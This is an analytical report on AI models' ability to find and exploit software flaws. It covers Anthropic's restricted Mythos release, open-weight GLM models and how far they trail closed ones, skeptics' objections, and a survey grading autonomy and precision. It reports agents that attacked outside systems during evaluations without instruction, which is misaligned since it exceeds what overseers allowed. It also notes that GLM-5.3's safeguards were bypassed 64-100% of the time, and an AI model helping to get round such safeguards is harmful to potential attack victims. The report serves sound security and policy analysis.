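On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, so a defender whose request looks suspicious still gets some help rather than a refusal. The release also made protection depend on how well those safeguards work. For the first nine weeks, an attacker had needed access that Anthropic would not give, but after the release an attacker could open an account and try to get past the safeguards.

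Security work is hard to police one request at a time, because a defender testing a fix and an intruder preparing an attack may ask for the same thing. Companies have responded by checking who is asking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. OpenAI offers registered defenders a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Registration identifies the account holder, which should deter some criminals and help investigators afterwards, but it doesn't reveal what a user intends to do or whether someone has stolen the account. Lbath and colleagues grade the evidence for access controls as weak because nobody has measured their effect on misuse.

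On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. DataFunTalk's *Testing GLM-5.2* describes an order to suspend access for all foreign citizens, including those working in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Access returned on July 1. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

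Citizenship is a poor test of whether someone is a defender. The order cut off foreign security teams along with foreign attackers, and it did not bind Chinese developers. One of them, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 within days of the order.

### Objections from those without access

Outsiders cannot check claims about a model they cannot use. Carlini and colleagues concede this and offer a partial remedy. They printed hashes for some unpublished flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but any change to the document would produce a different string. When Anthropic publishes the document, readers can confirm that it existed in April. This rules out inventing a finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic had thousands more like it.

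Anthropic chose which outsiders could test the model, including AISI and the security company XBOW. The results still confused people because, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some evaluators had tested an early version that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others the stronger version that Glasswing participants received. Readers who saw only results from the early version reasonably concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. If the model had been public, anyone who doubted the claim could have repeated the test.

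The restriction also left out many of the people who maintain important software. IAPS notes that Glasswing's known participants are mainly large technology firms, and that the program appears to exclude major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Volunteers who maintain free software depend on the partners and Anthropic choosing to examine their code.

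Anthropic's defenders can answer that large firms are a sensible place to start, because these firms' software runs on most of the world's computers and they have the staff to fix what they find. Open access alone would not have helped volunteers much, because the model costs about five times as much to run as Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. IAPS doubts that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report flaws to projects that pay little or nothing. The expense is a good reason to give small projects credits and help with fixes, but a weaker reason to keep the model from people who could have paid for it.

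Skeptics also say the restriction protected little, because researchers with other tools were already finding many of the same bugs, as Axios reported in June. Epoch AI partly agrees. It found that the model was clearly better at building exploits, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws for the same money. Anthropic was mainly worried about exploits, so these findings support its decision more than they undermine it. They also suggest that excluded maintainers may have lost less than they feared, since they could search for flaws with older models. But those maintainers missed out on a model that raises fewer false alarms, which volunteers with little time would have valued.

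Safeguards can also block defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for defensive work when the guardrails on US models blocked its requests. A registration scheme should prevent this if it can approve a victim during an attack.

The most serious objection to restriction is that other developers catch up. Supporters reply that they never expected to keep the ability scarce forever. AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "a preparation time", and Anthropic describes Glasswing as a head start. The value of restriction then depends on how long the head start lasts, which outsiders can estimate.

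### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, then released them under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. Axios reports that the company admitted it could not control what people did with the model afterwards.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a set of flaws in browser engines, the part of a browser that runs a website's code. The company describes the result as the arrival of the comparable models it had expected (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. The counts were 50 and 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range for the difference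 runs from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favor to about 6 in Mythos Preview's. The test therefore doesn't show that the models are equal, and Mythos Preview could still be noticeably better.

The gap looks larger in Z.ai's own figures. On ExploitBench, another test of building browser exploits, Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, which includes other kinds of software, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic calls it only modestly better. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and Anthropic's comparison counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 has probably caught up on some exploit-building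 tasks but not all of them.

Whether users can access a model's weights matters as much as its score. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful. But the broader point also has support from outside Anthropic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

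Some people doubt that any of this has done much harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. That is mildly reassuring, though victims rarely know which model an intruder used.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators usually take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on which tests they use and which models they compare.

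Lbath and colleagues report that CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, before GLM-5.3 existed. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shrunk.

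Epoch AI, which combines many security benchmarks into one index, puts GLM-5.3 further back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. Lbath and colleagues compared record scores on twelve benchmarks since 2024 and estimated a typical delay of about 8 months. Their figure is an average over more than two years, so it may describe the current delay less well than past ones.

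Another estimate comes from the security company Irregular, which runs models through simulated attacks with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress about eight months earlier in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. In separate tests on flaws that testers had planted in free software, code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Scores on familiar code can therefore overstate a model's ability. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so correcting for it may not change the gap between open and closed models much.

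Restricting access to a model may also lengthen the lag. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, a model that few people can query should be harder to copy than one released widely. Nobody has shown how much this affects the lag.

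### Whether the lead is long enough

The time left to install a fix is the lead minus the time it takes to write the fix. Lbath and colleagues examined reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws, had passed to vendors. In every year since 2016, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. In the table, 110 days is used as the typical time and a month is 30 days.

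| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag | Days left to install a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | About 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | 10 to 100 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 70 to 100 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | About 8 months | About 130 |

With an eight-month lead, users have about 130 days to install a typical fix, but with a four-month lead they have almost none. For Glasswing, we can use actual dates. About 143 days passed between April 7 and the end of Z.ai's two-week delay, which leaves users 33 days to install a typical fix if GLM-5.3 really is comparable to Mythos Preview.

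These figures are generous because they are based on defenders reporting every flaw on the first day. A flaw reported two months into an eight-month lead leaves 70 days. Half of all fixes take longer than the median, and attackers with older models can still exploit the patch gap.

Some vendors fix flaws much faster than the median. In 2026, Google Chrome's median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days. If a fix takes 40 days, a four-month lead leaves 80 days to install it, which is plenty for a browser that updates itself. So restriction can provide useful time for software like this.

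The benefit is much smaller where updates are slow. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a software fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of company computers. Adding 110 days to write the fix gives at least 290 days, longer than the eight-month estimate. A lead of a few months helps such companies only if they install fixes faster than they do now. Industrial operators are often slower still, and Glasswing appears to have left out several of their main suppliers.

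## Two readings of the progress so far

Restricting a model makes sense only if it can do something important that other tools can't. Some people think that Mythos Preview clearly can, and that AI systems have made expert security work cheap and repeatable. Others think the companies have claimed much more than they have shown.

### The view that AI has changed what is possible

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic call Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for security". One of their main reasons is a test on flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the test. They also describe exploits that the model wrote in hours and that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

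Their case also rests on cost. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against quoting that figure alone, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The fair figure is the cost of the whole search, which is still modest for a company that depends on the software.

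Google's threat analysts, who track hackers, describe a similar change in the May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. They call AI tools "expert-level force multipliers" for finding flaws and building exploits. For the first time, they had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped create. They had also seen the hacking group APT45 send a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check exploits. They thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

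In September they said they had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. By November they had seen such attacks, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. They titled that month's edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has moved the other way on one point. In April he described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he says he regrets this. He had reasoned that a model able to find serious flaws in every major system could probably break into nearly all of them. He now accepts that such a model may not be able to combine enough flaws to get in, and that only the best government hackers have ever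 shown they can break into iPhones remotely.

Wiblin says he is "50/50" on whether people have overstated the model's abilities, but he stands by his broader claim that AI has become a huge deal for security. He cites the rise in Firefox's monthly security fixes from 25 in January to 423 in April. He thinks society should respond to what AI can now do, and that it matters little how much of that is new to one model.

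Fox makes a similar argument in *5 Takes on Mythos*. Skeptics had said earlier models could already do much of this. Fox replies that if an ability counts as old because some model had it four months ago, progress must be very fast. That is a good reply to people who think little is happening, but it does not support Anthropic's claim that this model was a leap.

### The view that the claims run ahead of the evidence

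Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic had offered access to Mythos Preview to free software projects, and Stenberg accepted. The access never came through, so someone else scanned curl with it and sent him a report.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, after several hours of checking. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than the AI tools curl had already used. He also said that this was only one body of code and that the model might do much better on others.

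In the same post, Stenberg calls AI tools significantly better than any traditional code analyzer, though people often quote this verdict as if he doubted AI in general. His view of AI-written reports has changed a great deal. They were so bad in 2025 that curl closed its bug bounty in February 2026. In *ignore the slop*, he writes that the invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem now is the number of good ones.

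Two later events complicate his verdict. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a high-severity flaw in curl, the first since 2023. In November, the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and judged most of the rest to be ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if this continues. He doesn't know which model the scanner runs, so neither event is a second test of Mythos Preview. But the September flaw is good evidence that Anthropic's tools can find more than minor problems in curl.

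Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, doubted Anthropic's claims shortly after the announcement. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote that the model is "probably not as bad as they say", though he acknowledged that he had not used it. He quoted a friend who works in security and had not yet read all of Anthropic's material. The friend didn't doubt some of the results, but thought it was unclear what conditions the model had found the flaws under and how much people had helped. "To me, the conditions and the scenarios are what matter," the friend wrote. Marcus still praised Anthropic for holding the model back, and argued that governments should oversee such releases whether or not this model was as frightening as it sounded.

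A related complaint is that the most striking counts of flaws are given without the number of wrong reports, the number of runs the search took, or the money and staff time it used. A count means little without these figures. Carlini and colleagues give the number of runs and the cost for OpenBSD, but not for the thousands of other serious flaws they say the model found. By April, their contractors had checked the severity of only 198 reports.

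The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, looked at attacks instead of models. In CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written while Mythos Preview was still restricted, Jiwon Lim calls fears about AI-driven attacks "understandable, but misplaced". Lim argues that AI has made familiar methods such as phishing faster and cheaper without producing new kinds of attack, and that fully autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, one person used AI to work much faster but still directed every stage. Google's November findings have since made "aspirational" look out of date, though one example does not show that such attacks are common.

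Lim accepts that AI has changed something, and thinks that moderately skilled groups gain the most, because they know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the time and staff to work at this scale. That is close to saying that expert work has become cheap and repeatable. Lim and Google's analysts disagree less about what attackers do with AI than about how alarming it is.

### What each side stands to gain

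Anthropic sells access to the models whose abilities it describes, so impressive results help its business even when they are warnings. Google sells protection against the attacks its analysts report. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarizes the November findings and promotes its AI Threat Defense product on the same page. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on reducing risks from AI, and alarming news makes it easier to persuade them.

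Fox doubts that commercial motives explain Anthropic's behavior, because a company that spends over $1 billion training a model loses money by not selling it. This argument has some merit, but Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale nine weeks later, so it gave up less money than Fox supposed. The restriction also brought the company enormous publicity.

The skeptics have interests too, since other security companies compete with the AI laboratories and benefit when a famous model disappoints. AISLE (2026), which sells AI tools for finding flaws, opened its June announcement of six new curl vulnerabilities by recalling that Mythos had found one. But AISLE has a strong record. Stenberg credits it with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group has found.

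Maintainers have to spend time on every report, right or wrong. Curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that they could recover. Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by October they had 22 fixes waiting for a single release. Someone in that position has good reason to be impatient with trivial findings. Stenberg also sells support for curl, so he benefits when people believe it is secure. Marcus has argued for years that AI companies oversell their products, and has called for an international AI agency since 2023. CSIS sells no security products, but many of the figures Lim uses come from companies that do, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

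This is a reason to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Stenberg's praise for AI tools, though it doesn't settle who is right. The UK's AISI also has nothing to sell, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models".

### How the two sides talk past each other

Stenberg's scan tested the model's ability to find flaws, which was only part of Anthropic's announcement, but many people contrast the two as though they were about the same ability. The scan looked for flaws by reading curl's source code and confirmed them by reading it again. It did not test whether the model could build exploits, which is where Anthropic's evidence was strongest and where Epoch AI later found a clear improvement. The scan is still a fair test of Anthropic's claim that the model was much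 better at finding flaws, although curl was a hard case because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

Stenberg and Wiblin also disagree less than their headlines suggest, since both think that AI systems now find a great many real flaws. Stenberg asked whether Mythos Preview was better than its rivals and saw no sign that it was. Wiblin says this comparison hardly matters, because an ability that several companies have will spread faster than one that only Anthropic has.

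A third confusion is between ability and harm. Some skeptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. Wiblin replies that safeguards may be working, criminals may be slow to change their habits, or victims may not have noticed breaches yet.

The lack of a disaster is stronger evidence against a large gain for attackers if such a gain would probably have caused one by now. Suppose someone starts at even odds that attackers have gained a lot from AI. They think a large gain would have had a 30% chance of causing a public disaster by now, and that no such disaster would happen otherwise. Seeing none lowers their probability of a large gain only from 50% to about 41%. If the chance of a disaster given a large gain were 90%, seeing none would lower it to about 9%. Wiblin's reasons for giving little weight to the lack of a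 disaster were good in the spring of 2026, but they get weaker the longer capable models are widely available.

### Where they really disagree

Four disagreements remain, and evidence could settle each of them.

One question is how much the systems do unaided on real software. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody helped Mythos Preview find and exploit a flaw in FreeBSD after the first request. In web browsers, the model found and combined flaws by itself, but staff then worked with it to make some of the exploits more serious. Anthropic's side would gain most if outsiders with no special skill repeated such results and published every run, including failures, with the cost and the hours of human help. The skeptics would be right if success turned out to depend on experts who choose promising targets, correct the model and discard its mistakes.

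They also disagree about whether test scores carry over to real work. Carlini and colleagues moved away from tests based on known flaws, partly because Mythos Preview had nearly reached the top scores and partly because a model may remember the answers. A better test would give an older and a newer model the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, and have the maintainers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Many more confirmed flaws or working exploits from the newer model would show that its higher scores carry over to real work, but if the two did about equally well, the skeptics would have a strong case. Networks need a separate test, with defenders who are watching and responding, because AISI left open whether the model could break into well-defended systems, as Fox notes.

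The people who maintain the software should judge whether the reported flaws matter. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. But Anthropic paid them and sends them the bugs that look most severe, so the other reports may not hold up as well. Anthropic's case would be stronger if maintainers of many different projects independently rated a large share of the findings as serious. Stenberg complains that AI systems often report problems no user has ever run into, and the skeptics' case would be stronger if most projects had the same experience. Maintainers should count serious flaws separately, since one that lets a stranger run code on a user's machine can matter more than 40 trivial ones.

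The hardest disagreement to settle is whether attackers have gained. Good evidence of a gain would be a rise in the number of victims, or exploits arriving sooner after fixes come out, especially from groups that previously lacked the skill. A count of "AI-enabled" attacks is not good evidence, because it can rise simply because more groups have started using AI. CrowdStrike, for example, reported that attacks by groups using AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all groups probably use it by now. If so, every attack counts as "AI-enabled", however little AI contributed to it.

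The skeptics would be right if strong open-weight models circulated for a year or more while the number of victims and the speed of attacks stayed on their earlier trends. Google's November finding is modest evidence against them. Its analysts found data stolen from victims on the same server as the automated exploit system, which suggests that the operator was carrying out real attacks. But this doesn't show that the operator broke into more places than a skilled person working by hand would have.

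## What AI systems have done on real software

Published accounts of what AI systems do unaided are hard to compare. In some, a model flagged a suspicious line and a person did the rest, while in others, a system delivered a fix that a maintainer accepted. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues, from NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, put the evidence since 2024 on a common scale.

### How the survey grades a result

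The survey splits vulnerability research into four tasks. Discovery means reporting real flaws without being pointed to a particular suspected flaw. Validation means confirming or rejecting a candidate finding and, if it is real, producing a proof of vulnerability. Patching means delivering a correct fix. Patch validation means accepting correct fixes and rejecting wrong ones, even if they pass the tests.

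A system gets an autonomy level for each task, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A1 it advises a person who performs every action, and at A2 it carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target with no help. At A5 it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level.

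A second scale covers correctness. Results are C0 if most of them are wrong, C1 if most hold up, and C2 if they hold up as often as an expert's. Where nobody has published an expert rate, the survey uses about nine in ten. C3 means the same precision as C2, but in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A system gets credit for its autonomy level only if its results are C1 or higher.

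Each result also gets an evidence grade. E1 is a report by the organization that built the system. E2 is a report with details that outsiders can check, such as named targets or public advisories. E3 means an independent party confirmed the result. The survey treats flaws planted for a test separately, as benchmark results.

The correctness scale measures precision, the share of delivered findings that prove to be real. Lbath and colleagues chose it because people can check every finding a system delivers but can't count the flaws it missed, since nobody knows how many a real program contains. Maintainers can also use precision to estimate how much checking to expect. But a system can raise its precision by reporting only the findings it rates most likely to be real.

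The table gives the highest ratings by November 7, 2026, using only direct evidence from real software.

| Task | Developer's own staff | Selected partners | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Validate | A5, C1 | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A2, C2 |
| Validate a patch | A4, C2 | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

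The survey ranks autonomy ahead of correctness, so the C1 entries in the first column do not mean that developers get worse results than their partners. The A5 ratings come from agents that attacked outside systems during evaluations without being instructed to.

### Big Sleep, o3 and XBOW

Google's agent Big Sleep, running on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory flaw that was probably exploitable in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had given the agent recent changes to SQLite, each with its description, and asked it to look for related flaws that might remain. Attackers often exploit variants of flaws that have already been fixed, and the team thought that a concrete starting point suited the models of the time better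 than an open-ended search.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 processor-hours. This comparison is less favorable to the agent than it sounds, because SQLite's main public fuzzing set-up had never switched on the affected feature, and the fuzzer the team used works poorly on text formats such as database queries. Google Project Zero thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective. The announcement doesn't include the number of changes the agent reviewed or the number of its reports that were wrong, so it shows that an agent could find such a flaw but not how often.

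Sean Heelan, a security researcher, supplied both kinds of count in 2025. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes testing OpenAI's model o3 on the part of Linux that shares files over a network, where he had already found a flaw by hand. The model had no tools and could not run anything. Heelan chose about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told the model which type of flaw to look for, and asked it to prefer silence to a false alarm. He repeated this 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so either some runs produced two reports or a count is slightly off.)

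Eight correct reports out of 36 is a precision of 22%, which would be C0 on the survey's scale. More runs raise the chance of finding the flaw but don't improve precision. If each run has an 8% chance of success, 28 runs give about a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but also produce about eight false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs of 100. The gap of 8 to 3 could easily be due to chance, though Heelan reads it as a two- to threefold improvement by o3.

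When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines instead, o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it would take about 230 runs. But one of the other reports described a real, similar flaw that Heelan had not known about. He put the ratio of good reports to bad ones at about 1 to 50, and somebody who already understood the code had to pick out the good one.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, tried to automate that last step. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how its system tested live websites through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. The system had no access to the source code. Separate checks, which XBOW calls validators, tested each candidate finding, for example by opening the site in an automated browser to see whether the attack had worked. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became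 a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW credited the results to such checks and told an audience not to trust language models when they claim to have found a vulnerability. However, XBOW's account says that some of the validators used a language model.

By June 2025, XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. The companies that received them had closed 886 of the reports, and Lbath and colleagues say that 72% of those were genuine. The share is that high only if duplicates count as genuine. According to XBOW's own breakdown, the companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303, most of which they had not fixed. A further 208 reports were duplicates, and 245 were merely informative or did not apply.

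Counting duplicates as correct is fair, because they usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first. But the owners learned of a new flaw from at most 433 reports, or 49% of those closed. Some of the 245 were probably correct too, since many of those marked informative went to companies whose rules exclude certain kinds of flaw. The same breakdown contradicts XBOW's claim that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

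Most of the flaws XBOW reported were of modest severity. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled bug hunters who earn a living from many small bugs. XBOW's figures for the previous 90 days fit that description fairly well, with 589 reports rated medium or low and 296 rated high or critical.

XBOW's staff also reviewed each report before submitting it, as HackerOne's rules required, so the 72% reflects the work of both the system and its reviewers. The survey counts this case as the first A4 result. Excluding it would move the date of the first A4 result only to August 2025, when an agent for testing Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it had reported.

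### The AI Cyber Challenge

Planting flaws in software makes it possible to count the ones a system misses. DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, the successor to its 2016 contest between automated systems. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java. They wrote most of these flaws for the contest, basing them on past ones, so that the language models could not simply recall the answers.

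DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Early coverage gave 77% and 61% because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The average cost was about $152 per task. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%, but the organizers changed the rules and gave the teams more support before the final.

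These totals combine the work of seven teams, so no single system reached 86%. The figure is also weak evidence of precision, because the scoring was lenient toward mistakes. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system lost only 6% of its points on a task if half its submissions for that task were wrong. The organizers wanted to leave room for experiments, which is reasonable in a contest, but a maintainer would find a system that is wrong half the time exhausting.

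The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. On the planted flaws, the teams had done about equally well in both languages. If they could patch real C flaws 68% of the time and each attempt were independent, they would fail at all six only about once in a thousand contests. The attempts were probably not independent, but the result is still a reason to suspect that planted flaws are easier to fix than real ones.

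After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important software outside the contest. By March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in that software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Nine findings in ten

Claude Mythos Preview has the survey's highest correctness rating, C3. Carlini and colleagues gave each run of the model a copy of a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. To keep hundreds of runs from finding the same flaw, they pointed each one at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another run of the model then reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones, and contractors checked the remaining reports before they went to maintainers.

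The search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, both in code that people had examined many times. The model also found a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but could not build a working exploit for it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit too.

By May 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms had assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them, which is a very good rate for code this well studied. However, Anthropic published the figure and had been sending the most severe-looking reports for checking first, so the 1,752 are probably not a random sample. In addition, most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, which are easier to confirm automatically than flaws of logic or permission.

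In October 2026 an open-weight model reached a similar figure on a program with many flaws of the harder kind. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness on a service that passes requests to language models. The two largest groups of flaws, almost half of the total, were ways around the service's rules and ways to make it contact the wrong computer. A memory checker would have been little help with either. None of the flaws was public when the tests began, so the models could not have memorized them from published reports.

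Each model examined about 150 files and then reviewed its own findings in a separate session. A different model checked the findings that remained, and a new finding counted only if a proof of vulnerability ran successfully on a local copy. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, with 94.5% of its reports correct. This figure is the highest of 24 and comes from about 106 reports over two runs, of which about six were false. If five more of those reports had been false, the figure would have been below 90%.

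The model achieved this partly by reporting few flaws. It found about 50 real flaws per run, while all the models together found 265. Of the 100 reports it discarded during its own review, 66 described real flaws, although some repeated flaws it had kept elsewhere. The April version of the same model found 69 real flaws per run but made about 25 false reports, compared with about three for the later version.

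GLM-5.3, by contrast, found 121 real flaws per run, more than twice as many as DeepSeek, with a precision of 85%. On the survey's scale that is C1, a class below DeepSeek. A volunteer with an hour to spare would reasonably prefer DeepSeek's reports, while a company searching its own code would do better with GLM-5.3. Running both would be better still, because no model found every flaw and 14% of the flaws were found by only one model.

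Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that maintainers had not judged these flaws, and might accept some as known risks or have protections elsewhere that the models could not see. The survey bases its C2 rating for open-weight models on this one study, so that rating is less certain than it looks in the table. The rating below it has better support, because in April 2026 the makers of Chrome confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

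### A reporter with no coding experience

Specialists built the harness or chose the code in all of these tests. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter at CyberScoop, describes trying to find a flaw with two free models and a laptop. In six hours, Otto found, tested and reported one in an add-on for WordPress, the website software. More than 40,000 sites use the add-on. The flaw was confirmed by a third party within 24 hours and received a CVE record.

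Otto relied on AI models for the expertise. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 helped choose the target, suggesting WordPress add-ons and then those that manage files. Otto also learned from the models what to install, what to search for in the code, and what unfamiliar terms meant. An attacker could use the flaw to make a logged-in administrator's browser carry out unwanted changes to a site.

Otto had the idea, decided how ambitious to be, and did the work on the computer. He wanted software that people used but that thousands of experts had not already searched, which ruled out abandoned programs and Linux. He then followed the models' directions, often without knowing why a step mattered.

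This case rates about A1 on the survey's scale, since the models advised a person who performed the actions. It suggests that a beginner can find a real flaw without an agent that works alone. One success is not enough to support Otto's conclusion that for many kinds of bug "the barrier for discovery has disappeared." Reporters who try this and find nothing rarely write about it, and Gemini had steered Otto toward a kind of software in which people often find flaws. But the case does show that the barrier was low for at least one person with no training who used free models.

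### AI-written fixes

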